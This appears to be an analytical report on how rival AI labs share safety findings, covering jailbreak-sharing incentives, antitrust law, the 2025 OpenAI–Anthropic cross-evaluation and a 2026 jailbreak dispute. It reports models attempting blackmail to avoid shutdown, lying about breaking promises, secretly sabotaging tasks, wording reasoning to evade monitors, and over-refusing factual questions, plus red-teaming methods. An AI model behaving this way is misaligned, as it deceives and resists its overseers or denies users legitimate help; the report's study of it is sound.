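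Repeated dealings can solve the problem in the example. Suppose each lab shares until it catches the other holding back, and then stops for good. A lab that always shares earns 3 points a round, while one that holds back earns 5 once and nothing after that. If *p* is the chance that there will be another round, steady sharing earns 3/(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 5 whenever *p* is above 0.4. The Forum's members presumably expect to deal with each other for years, so their *p* should be well above that.

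A lab that withholds findings is hard to catch. If lab B sends nothing for three months, lab A cannot tell whether lab B found no jailbreaks or found ten and kept them. A count of contributions would help a little, but a lab could raise its count by sending trivial items. A broker that saw each lab's internal test results could compare what the lab had found with what it had shared. The public summaries do not describe the Forum as having that access.

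A common danger can also make sharing worthwhile. A disaster caused by one lab's model could bring new regulation and public anger on all of them. Suppose lab A gains 3 points when lab B fixes a flaw, because a disaster becomes less likely, and lab B gains the same when lab A fixes one. Lab A now does better by sharing whatever lab B does: it gets 6 points instead of 5 if lab B shares, and 1 instead of 0 if lab B does not. This gives the Forum a good reason to concentrate on the most severe risks, where labs' interests overlap most.

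Legal protections and covered uses reduce what a lab loses by disclosing information, but that may not be enough. If the loss in the original example fell from 2 points to 1, the lab would still do better by keeping quiet. Sharing becomes the better choice only when the lab gains more than it loses, whether through later favours, a better reputation or a lower risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

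### The argument over narrow scope

The Forum presents the agreement's limits as deliberate. It argues that a well-defined set of risks brings together the teams that build defences and lets them exchange what they need. Under a vague mandate, it says, firms send each other too many reports of little value, and important warnings get lost because nobody is clearly responsible for receiving them. Meserole similarly advised Congress that channels for severe AI risks should put "signal" ahead of volume.

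This is a good argument for limiting what the agreement covers. Six competitors are more likely to keep sharing jailbreaks than training methods, and the channel protects people only if firms keep using it. The argument also partly supports voluntary participation, since a firm that had to share everything it found might look less hard or write less down. The free-rider problem remains, but compulsory sharing would require someone to inspect the firms, and they have not given the Forum that role.

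The argument is a weaker justification for the secrecy. The Forum could publish how many items members exchanged in a year, how many firms contributed, and how often a recipient changed a safeguard, without revealing any jailbreaks. It could probably also publish the agreement's rules, perhaps with some security details removed. Outsiders could then judge whether members use the channel often or hardly at all. The Forum may worry that totals would embarrass members who share little, but that embarrassment might encourage them to share more.

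Narrow scope also does not help when members disagree. The public summaries do not explain who decides how serious a warning is or whether the recipient has to act on it. Researchers outside the labs already face this problem when they report jailbreaks directly. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-authors draw on his experience as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. They write that labs do listen, but contest the severity of findings, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act.

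Labs may listen more closely to a fellow member than to an outside researcher, since they also depend on that member for warnings. But judging by what the Forum has published, a member has no more power than an outsider to make another lab act. If lab A tells lab B about a flaw and lab B calls it minor, the exchange can end there.

The Frontier Model Forum addressed part of this problem in November 2026 with its rating system for cyber jailbreaks. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the method is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic had already offered an early draft of its own scale when it returned Claude Fable 5 to service. A common scale lets lab A and lab B see which of the four scores they disagree about. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it did not appoint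 anyone in its announcement to choose between ratings that differ.

### Plans to include other labs and governments

The Forum wants to open the channel to firms outside its membership. In February 2026 it announced plans for a pilot, starting with other developers of frontier models, and it repeated the aim in May. Its September list of publications included no announcement that the pilot had begun.

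The case for including more labs is strong, because attackers can choose whichever model is easiest to abuse. In FAR.AI's test, one of the two models that broke came from outside the Forum, and warning only the six members leaves that model vulnerable. However, the Forum has not explained whether a firm could join the sharing agreement without meeting the safety conditions for membership.

Every additional firm also makes a leak more likely and free riding harder to notice. The Forum could reduce the risk by sharing only some categories of information with newcomers at first, such as jailbreaks that members have already fixed. Chinese labs would be especially hard to admit. Some of their models are widely used, so they could benefit from warnings about jailbreaks, but they are also the main suspects in the distillation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are trying to stop. Export-control law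 may also limit what US firms can send them.

The Forum plans separate channels for sharing information with governments "as needed" and has promised to explore what information would be appropriate to share. Many labs already brief the US government individually, including through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. A channel through the Forum could give officials information from several companies at once, but the companies might share less with each other for fear of regulators.

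In his testimony, Meserole asked for clear rules on how agencies treat sensitive information that companies provide voluntarily, including when the public could obtain it. A lab that sends CAISI a working jailbreak needs to know that the agency will not later have to release it.

The Forum has also said it hopes to distribute safety tools that are too dangerous to publish, such as data that shows exactly which biology questions a model should refuse. This would make it more like a broker, because it would have to store sensitive material and decide who was fit to receive it. It has not published rules for either task.

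## What the law allows rival labs to exchange

Competition law is the main legal limit on what rival labs can tell each other. It lets them share many safety findings, but the boundary is vague and mistakes are expensive. Labs also have to consider trade secrets, export controls and public-records requests, and they may have to report some of what they learn from each other to a government.

### How an exchange can break competition law

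Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade, which courts read as a ban on unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, are always illegal. For most others, including most exchanges of information, judges apply a "rule of reason" and ask whether the arrangement harms competition more than it helps. Customers who win a private lawsuit collect three times their losses, so a lab has reason to fear even a case it would probably win.

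Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. Companies can defend an agreement that promotes progress and benefits consumers, provided it restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it. The European Commission can fine violators up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

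Companies can break either law without signing anything. If lab A tells lab B that it will raise prices in March and lab B then raises its own, a court may infer an agreement. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that a single meeting between competitors can be enough.

Information is competitively sensitive if it helps a firm predict what a rival will do. Future prices and launch plans are the clearest examples. The ratings below apply these general principles to AI labs, and no court has ruled on them:

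| What the labs exchange | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Low | It helps each lab repair its own model and reveals little about business plans |
| Test results for a public model | Low | Any customer could run similar tests |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Medium | They show how good a coming product is |
| A planned release date | High | A rival can time its own launch around it |
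| A promise to hold back a release | Highest | It limits what customers can buy |

### Why a joint delay is riskier than a shared jailbreak

Suppose lab A sends lab B a jailbreak that works on both labs' new models, and lab B postpones its launch by two weeks to fix the flaw. Lab B makes that decision alone, and lab A remains free to launch first. If the labs instead agree that neither will launch until both are ready, customers lose the chance to buy from the faster one. That is an agreement to restrict supply, even though the safety reason is the same.

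US courts are unsympathetic to the argument that competition itself is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

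Two antitrust cases against carmakers suggest when technical cooperation between rivals becomes unlawful. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American manufacturers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing the controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to the firms' work on common technical standards. By analogy, labs could probably develop a deception test together, but should be wary of agreeing on the score a model must reach before any of them will sell it.

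AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" refers to the suspicion that established firms want protection from newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

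In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The claim, covered in AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), is only an allegation. Days earlier, OpenAI's policy chief had said that safety talks with Anthropic and Google had been under way for several weeks, according to the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle. Private plaintiffs can still sue over such talks even if the government approves of them.

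Few antitrust specialists seem to want a special exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven unnamed experts on whether a coordinated slowdown deserves one. Most thought existing law was adequate, and several wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The sample is small, but the experts were considering a harder case than cross-lab review, which doesn't require anyone to delay a product. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

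### US protections for sharing cyber threats

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce US antitrust law, issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyber threats. They concluded that properly designed sharing was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, because the information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. Information about a jailbreak is also usually technical and reveals little about either. The agencies do not appear to have withdrawn the statement, but it describes only how they approach such sharing and cannot stop a private lawsuit.

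The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) gives stronger protection because Congress wrote it into law. Companies may exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists further protections, including limits on liability, an exemption from public-records requests and safeguards for legally privileged material.

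The act fits some kinds of AI safety information much better than others. A prompt that makes an AI agent leak private files probably counts as a threat indicator, because it attacks a computer system. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a virus probably doesn't count, because it could harm people without compromising any computer. The act also excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, which may leave out some adversarial distillation. It offers little help with sharing lab A's training method, which is neither a cyber threat nor a defence against one.

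Companies have also had trouble knowing whether the act would remain in force. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. The president signed another renewal on 3 February, after that deadline had passed (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). This renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date (Brown, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A further extension in September keeps the act in force until 11 December 2026.

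Congress was still arguing over a longer renewal in November. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House's annual defence bill would extend the act for ten years, but the Senate's version would not. Senator Rand Paul wants any long renewal to include limits on a federal cybersecurity agency that he accuses of threatening free speech.

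The effect of the lapses is unclear. Computer Weekly judged that the first one had a limited effect on real sharing, but *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes an executive who said that some organisations had paused their programmes until the protections returned. Both could be true, since companies may keep exchanging routine warnings while their lawyers block anything unusual, and cross-lab safety review would be very unusual.

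### The guidance that used to favour third parties

For years, US guidance gave companies a reason to exchange information through a third party. In 1996 the Justice Department and FTC described a "safety zone" for healthcare providers that wanted to compare prices or wages. An exchange qualified if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each figure. No provider could account for more than a quarter of a figure, and it had to be impossible to identify individual contributors. Lawyers in other industries also used the test.

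The Justice Department withdrew that guidance in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Department officials argued that software now made it possible to draw useful conclusions from old or combined data. The same year, the department sued Agri Stats, a firm that collected data from meat producers, alleging that its reports were detailed enough to help those producers track their competitors.

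In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. Mondaq's *DOJ, FTC Seek Public Comment on Restoring Guidelines Governing Competitor Collaborations* quotes their explanation that the guidelines "no longer provide reliable guidance". Guidelines only explain how officials expect to apply the law, so the withdrawal did not make third-party exchanges illegal, but a lab's lawyer can no longer cite a published safe zone.

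In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines, and the Justice Department listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Neither agency appears to have published a letter or opinion on AI safety cooperation. Labs could also register a joint testing project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Registration guarantees that courts will judge the project under the rule of reason, and it limits private plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of three times that amount.

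### The request for clarity and the bill that followed

In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) asked Congress in June for clearer guidance on antitrust, export controls and public records. He did not ask for an exemption, and doing so would have fitted poorly with his promise not to lobby. At the hearing, according to Legis1, he said that antitrust limits had prevented even basic industry conversations about distillation. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that three members were already exchanging information on the subject. Perhaps the lawyers allowed some exchanges and blocked others, but this is unclear from the public accounts.

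Seven weeks later, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill that would go further than guidance. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Sen. Adam Schiff's office, 2026) presents it mainly as a defence against foreign distillation attacks, but the bill's text is much broader. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would exempt companies that exchange information or assistance about a list of severe AI risks, including help with biological weapons and models that deceive or evade their overseers. Assistance includes software, data and staff. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

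As drafted, the exemption could cover a review of lab A's method for reducing deception, if the deception is serious enough to weaken human oversight. Lab A could supply two versions of its model, and lab B could supply the tests and the people to run them. But protecting against that risk would have to be essentially the labs' only purpose. Lab B also wants to use the method in a product it sells, so a plaintiff could argue that its purpose was partly commercial. Lab B would have to prove otherwise, and would need internal controls to limit other uses of what it received.

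The bill would even protect an agreement to delay a release, as long as the labs first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. They would not have to wait for approval, but the department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the covered risks overall. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so outsiders would be unable to see what the labs had agreed to. This is a generous rule for the riskiest kind of cooperation. The protection for sharing information is easier to defend because it explicitly excludes price-fixing and exchanges of price or cost data.

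### Trade secrets and export controls

Even with an antitrust exemption, a lab could lose trade secret protection by sharing its secrets. US and EU law protect a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lab can show its training method to a reviewer under a confidentiality contract without losing that protection, but it may lose it permanently if it shows the method to someone with no duty to keep it confidential.

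The recipient takes a risk too. If lab B sees lab A's method in March and launches something similar in September, lab A may sue. Lab B would then need evidence that its engineers developed their version independently, so its lawyers might prefer that the engineers never see lab A's material.

Export controls depend on who sees the material as well as where it goes, so a US lab may "export" controlled technology by showing it to a foreign colleague in California. The rules generally exempt published information, but labs share their most sensitive findings privately because they don't want to publish them. Many test results probably need no licence. Model weights and detailed weapons-related material need closer checking, and the US government's 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gives labs another reason for caution.

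### Public-records requests

If a lab gives material to a government body, journalists and competitors may ask for it. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company has supplied. The Supreme Court read this exemption broadly in 2019, so an agency could probably refuse to release lab A's training records.

The agency's own conclusions have less protection, because the exemption covers information that came from outside the government. If CAISI tested lab A's method and concluded that it does not work, lab A could not rely on this exemption to keep that conclusion private. The agency might be able to use another exemption, such as the one for internal deliberations.

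The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so it falls under Britain's own freedom of information law. That law protects information supplied in confidence, but officials must weigh secrecy against the public interest before withholding some commercial information. A private broker would not normally have to answer public-records requests in either country, though a court could still order it to produce documents.

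### When a warning starts a reporting deadline

The Frontier Model Forum warns against sharing schemes that "inadvertently trigger reporting obligations". The danger comes from deadlines that begin when a company learns of an incident, since another lab's warning may be how it learns. Three laws matter most:

| Law | Who must receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
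| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| The EU AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the EU's voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |

Suppose an engineer at lab B is using lab A's agent for ordinary programming, notices that the agent has disabled lab A's monitoring, and tells lab A. If the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, SB 53 gives lab A 15 days to report it. The Forum worries that this duty gives lab A a reason to prefer not to know.

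The worry seems overstated for findings from a planned safety review. SB 53 does not count deception that appears in a test designed to provoke it. Its other categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. The EU definition of a serious incident also requires harm, including serious damage to health or disruption of critical infrastructure. Finding 12 misleading answers in 100 trials would not meet either standard. A review that examined a lab's incident records would be more likely to uncover something reportable.

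The Forum also objects to deadlines set as if a company had already worked out what caused an incident. A short first report followed by a fuller one would address much of that concern.

### What changes when a broker handles the material

A broker can reduce several of these risks by controlling what each lab learns. In the invented review of lab A's training method, it could work like this:

1. Each lab signs a confidentiality contract with the broker. Lab A sends two versions of its model and lab B sends its private tests. Neither lab's engineers see the other's material, so there is less chance of a trade-secret claim later.
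2. The broker removes anything the review does not need, such as prices, customer names and release dates. It also replaces product names with neutral labels.
3. It runs the tests and reports only the totals.
4. If the result would reveal too much about an unreleased product, the broker tells lab A at once but waits until the launch to tell lab B.
5. Each lab decides separately what to do.

Combining results hides little when only two labs take part. If a broker reports that their models lied in 9% of answers on average, and lab A knows its own figure is 10%, lab A can work out that lab B's is 8%. With six labs, lab A could work out only the average of the other five. A delayed warning may also arrive too late to help if lab B has already launched its own model.

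An agreement that would be illegal between labs is still illegal if they make it through a broker. US courts call this kind of coordination between competitors a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy. If a broker asks five labs to hold back their models for sixty days and each agrees because the others have, a court could find that the labs agreed with one another to delay. It is safer for the broker to send each lab its findings and leave the release decision to that lab.

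A lab that uses a broker still has its other legal duties. Material that crosses a border may still need an export licence, and the lab must still report a serious incident once the broker tells it about one. The proposed US exemption might not help if the broker is a government body, because the bill covers exchanges between "non-Federal entities" and borrows a definition that excludes foreign governments.

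A broker can also break antitrust law itself. In the 1970s, the company Hydrolevel sold a safety device for boilers. An executive at its main competitor helped run the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and his colleagues arranged for the society to issue a letter suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and the competitor's sales staff used it to win customers. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society liable, even though its leadership had not approved the scheme. A broker that borrows its reviewers from the labs would run the same legal risk whenever a reviewer judged a competitor's model.

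## Two cases of labs testing rivals' models without a broker

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without a broker in 2025, by mutual agreement. A second case, in June 2026, ended with a government order. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model, Amazon's chief executive told US officials, and the model was offline worldwide by the next night.

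### The 2025 exercise and its terms

The testing took place in June and July 2025, and both companies published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that powered ChatGPT at the time. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The Claude models could reason first or answer directly, depending on a setting, and OpenAI usually left reasoning on.

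OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public API, the connection that customers' software uses, so it did not need the models' weights or training data. For the tests, each company relaxed some safeguards outside its models that stay in place for ordinary customers, because a filter that blocks dangerous questions would have hidden how the model itself responds.

The two labs set these terms between themselves. Each ran its own tests and wrote its own report, and OpenAI's account mentions no outside body that approved the plan or judged the results. Apollo Research had helped OpenAI design one group of tests but did not act as a referee. Lawfare suggests that the companies may have tested only released models because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

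### What the two labs found

OpenAI tested the Claude models in four areas and compared them with its own:

| Area | What the testers did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the right instructions | Tried to extract a secret password, or to talk the model out of rules it had received earlier | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores on the password; the Claude models slightly beat o3 on keeping to the rules |
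| Jailbreaks | Asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 versions | The Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| Invented facts | Asked hard factual questions without web access | The Claude models often declined to answer; OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes |
| Scheming | Ran 13 staged tasks 100 times each, all designed to tempt the model into misbehaving | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

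The Claude models declined to answer much more often on some subjects than on others. On one set of short factual questions, Sonnet 4 declined 81% of those about music and Opus 4 declined 62%, but each declined only 33% of those about history. Declining avoided many mistakes, but when the models did answer, they were right about as often as o3.

In one of the scheming tasks, an AI agent has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, then faces a situation in which the tool would produce a much better result. The testers checked whether the agent broke its promise and whether it lied about it afterwards. Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tasks with reasoning on than with it off. OpenAI could measure this difference from outside, but researchers would probably need to know how Anthropic had trained the model in order to explain it.

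The testers also read some of the models' reasoning. Before lying, o3 typically wrote that it would. Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying even when it went on to deceive, which would make it harder to monitor.

Anthropic's researchers focused on how the models behaved in long, simulated conversations. According to an unofficial summary of their report on the OpenAI models, AI agents built on Claude held thousands of these conversations. One agent ran 50 investigations of about 100 turns each on every model. The researchers also wrote fictional scenarios by hand in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

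Anthropic's researchers found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after only a direct request. But they judged o3 better aligned than their own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Every model they tested, including Claude, would try blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave it a strong enough reason and an easy opportunity.

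Anthropic also tested whether models could secretly sabotage a task. The Claude models succeeded more often, but mainly because they were better at long tasks in general. Once the researchers accounted for that, o4-mini was relatively effective at sabotage.

These results are out of date because OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published them, and both companies have since replaced all six models several times. The exercise is now more useful as evidence of how well two rivals can test each other without a broker.

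### How far the results can be trusted

The labs' findings are most convincing where different tests produced similar results. VentureBeat noted that both companies found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than reasoning models. However, OpenAI found o4-mini strongly resistant to jailbreaks, while Anthropic found it quite willing to help with harmful requests. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI had mostly tried to trick the model with disguised questions, whereas Anthropic had simulated users who often asked directly.

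The labs also seemed to disagree about which models refused too much, because they measured different kinds of refusal. OpenAI emphasised how often the Claude models refused factual questions. Anthropic measured how often models declined tasks they should have done, and found that o3 had the highest rate, at about 4% in extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Somebody who read only one of the reports could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which company's models were overcautious, and nobody was responsible for reconciling the two.

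Each lab used tools it had built around its own models. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming tasks by looking for weaknesses in its smaller reasoning models. In another test, the testers took attacks that people had found to work on OpenAI's models and replayed them word for word on Claude. This probably helped the Claude models, since an attack designed for one model may not work on another.

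The automatic grader had the opposite effect. In one jailbreak test, a landlord asked how to turn away families, old people and people with disabilities without appearing to break the law. Opus 4 gave lawful advice on screening tenants, but the grader marked this as a failure because the model had not refused. OpenAI's staff reviewed many of the errors by hand and concluded that they explained most of the apparent lead of OpenAI's reasoning models over the Claude models. Without that review, OpenAI would have published a misleading comparison that favoured itself.

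Anthropic admitted similar problems. It relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the conversations, which could have introduced bias. Most of its tests used a text format that did not suit OpenAI's API and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests also required the tester to write the start of the model's answer, which OpenAI did not let outside users do.

Designing a fair comparison required judgement. OpenAI's models accept separate instructions from the software developer, a feature Claude lacked. OpenAI left these instructions out to make the comparison more equal, but this also made it less like the way customers use OpenAI's models. In a test where the model had to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answer, adding them raised o3's score above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. A neutral referee could reasonably have chosen either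 version, or asked for both.

### Has anyone repeated it?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a second exercise of this kind, and no other pair of leading labs seems to have published one. The 2026 talks between OpenAI and Anthropic on further testing ended without a deal.

One-sided testing has continued. Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that participants in its fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, had generated over 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. They compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experiments. Its authors include staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but nobody from a rival lab.

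A lab can do this sort of work without negotiating with its competitors, but those competitors will not have agreed to relax their safeguards for the tests or to respond to the findings.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute, day by day

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before the release. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

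Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way through. For *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) interviewed more than half a dozen people on various sides to reconstruct what happened next. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds the times of many of the events, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) covers the end of the dispute.

| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
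|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells White House officials about the finding, then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
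| 14 June | Senior Anthropic technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The talks have ended with the order still in place |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again |

The Commerce Department's order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

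According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials with concerns on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios did not name them, so it isn't clear whether they had tested the model themselves or were reacting to Amazon's report.

### Was it a jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers documented their finding as a jailbreak, according to Herrera and Nolan. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, also called it a jailbreak and attributed it to a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government. An Amazon spokesperson told several outlets that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details.

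Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the research after Anthropic showed it to her. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote in a post quoted in Ma's *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (2026). She argued that the researchers had used the model for the kind of work that defenders of computer systems need it to do. But she also said, in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), that the researchers had been trying to get past Fable's guardrails. Her objection seems to be mainly that what they obtained was not dangerous.

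Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, took a similar view. GeekWire quotes him as saying that Fable had found bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information."

Anthropic's position was somewhere in between. On 12 June it called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak. By 30 June it accepted that Amazon had found a way to bypass the safeguards, but classed it as minor. Anthropic had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, to be more certain of catching the harmful ones. It compared this to a safety margin, because someone could get past the filters without necessarily reaching anything harmful.

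Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to define a jailbreak. Amazon found one if the term covers any prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block. A stricter definition would also require the result to be dangerous, and the outside experts who spoke about the research thought Amazon hadn't shown that. The companies and the government had no agreed scale for severity, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after the order.

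### Could other models do the same?

A jailbreak adds little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic made this argument from the first day, saying that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. By the end of June it had tested the claim more fully, and it reported that its own Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the software flaws in Amazon's report. Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one of those flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried could do this too, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

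Government officials were not persuaded and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, according to Herrera and Nolan. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats, because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set.

Anthropic and the officials seem to have been answering different questions. Anthropic compared what Amazon had got out of Fable with what other models could produce. Officials were probably more worried about what else someone might get out of Fable, because its underlying model was better at hacking than any other on sale. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence on the first question but weaker evidence on the second.

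Amazon's research may not settle the dispute either. Moussouris said the researchers tried their method on flaws that were already public and on flaws they had planted in their own code. Such tests can show that a safeguard failed, but they are a poor guide to whether the method would help an attacker find a serious new flaw. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Nobody outside the dispute appears to have published a replication of Amazon's tests or Anthropic's comparison.

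There were also reports that someone had already used the method. Nolan cites a Semafor report that government officials suspected a group linked to China, although Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

### Did Amazon tell Anthropic first?

The published accounts contradict each other about whom Amazon told first. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", and that Jassy mentioned the finding to officials later, on a call already scheduled about another subject. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), which first ran on the financial site TheStreet, states that Amazon reported the finding to the Commerce Department before informing Anthropic.

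Herrera and Nolan's version is better supported. They spoke to people on several sides, including two sources familiar with Amazon, while the Miami Herald article gives no source for its claim about the order of events. However, people close to Amazon had an obvious reason to say that the company had behaved properly. Anthropic's posts do not settle the matter. On 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order, but it did not say when or from whom it had received the report.

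Even on the account kinder to Amazon, any private warning gave Anthropic two days at most to respond, because Fable came out on a Tuesday and Jassy was speaking to officials by Thursday. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly give its maker weeks or months to fix it before they go public. Amazon didn't publish its finding, but telling the government had more serious consequences than most publications do.

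It is also unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico report, based on an unnamed source, that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, Amazon was closer to a government adviser than to a lab reporting a rival. That would help explain why the finding reached officials so quickly, but Anthropic would still have had little chance to respond.

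### What the government wanted from Anthropic

Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials told Axios they had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and said a fix or a pause would have prevented the order.

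People close to Anthropic describe the day very differently. They said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, and that the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat. Anthropic also said in a statement that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the written order did not explain the specific concern. Both sides agree that Anthropic argued the finding was minor. The company may have seen this as a technical rebuttal, while officials took it as a refusal to cooperate.

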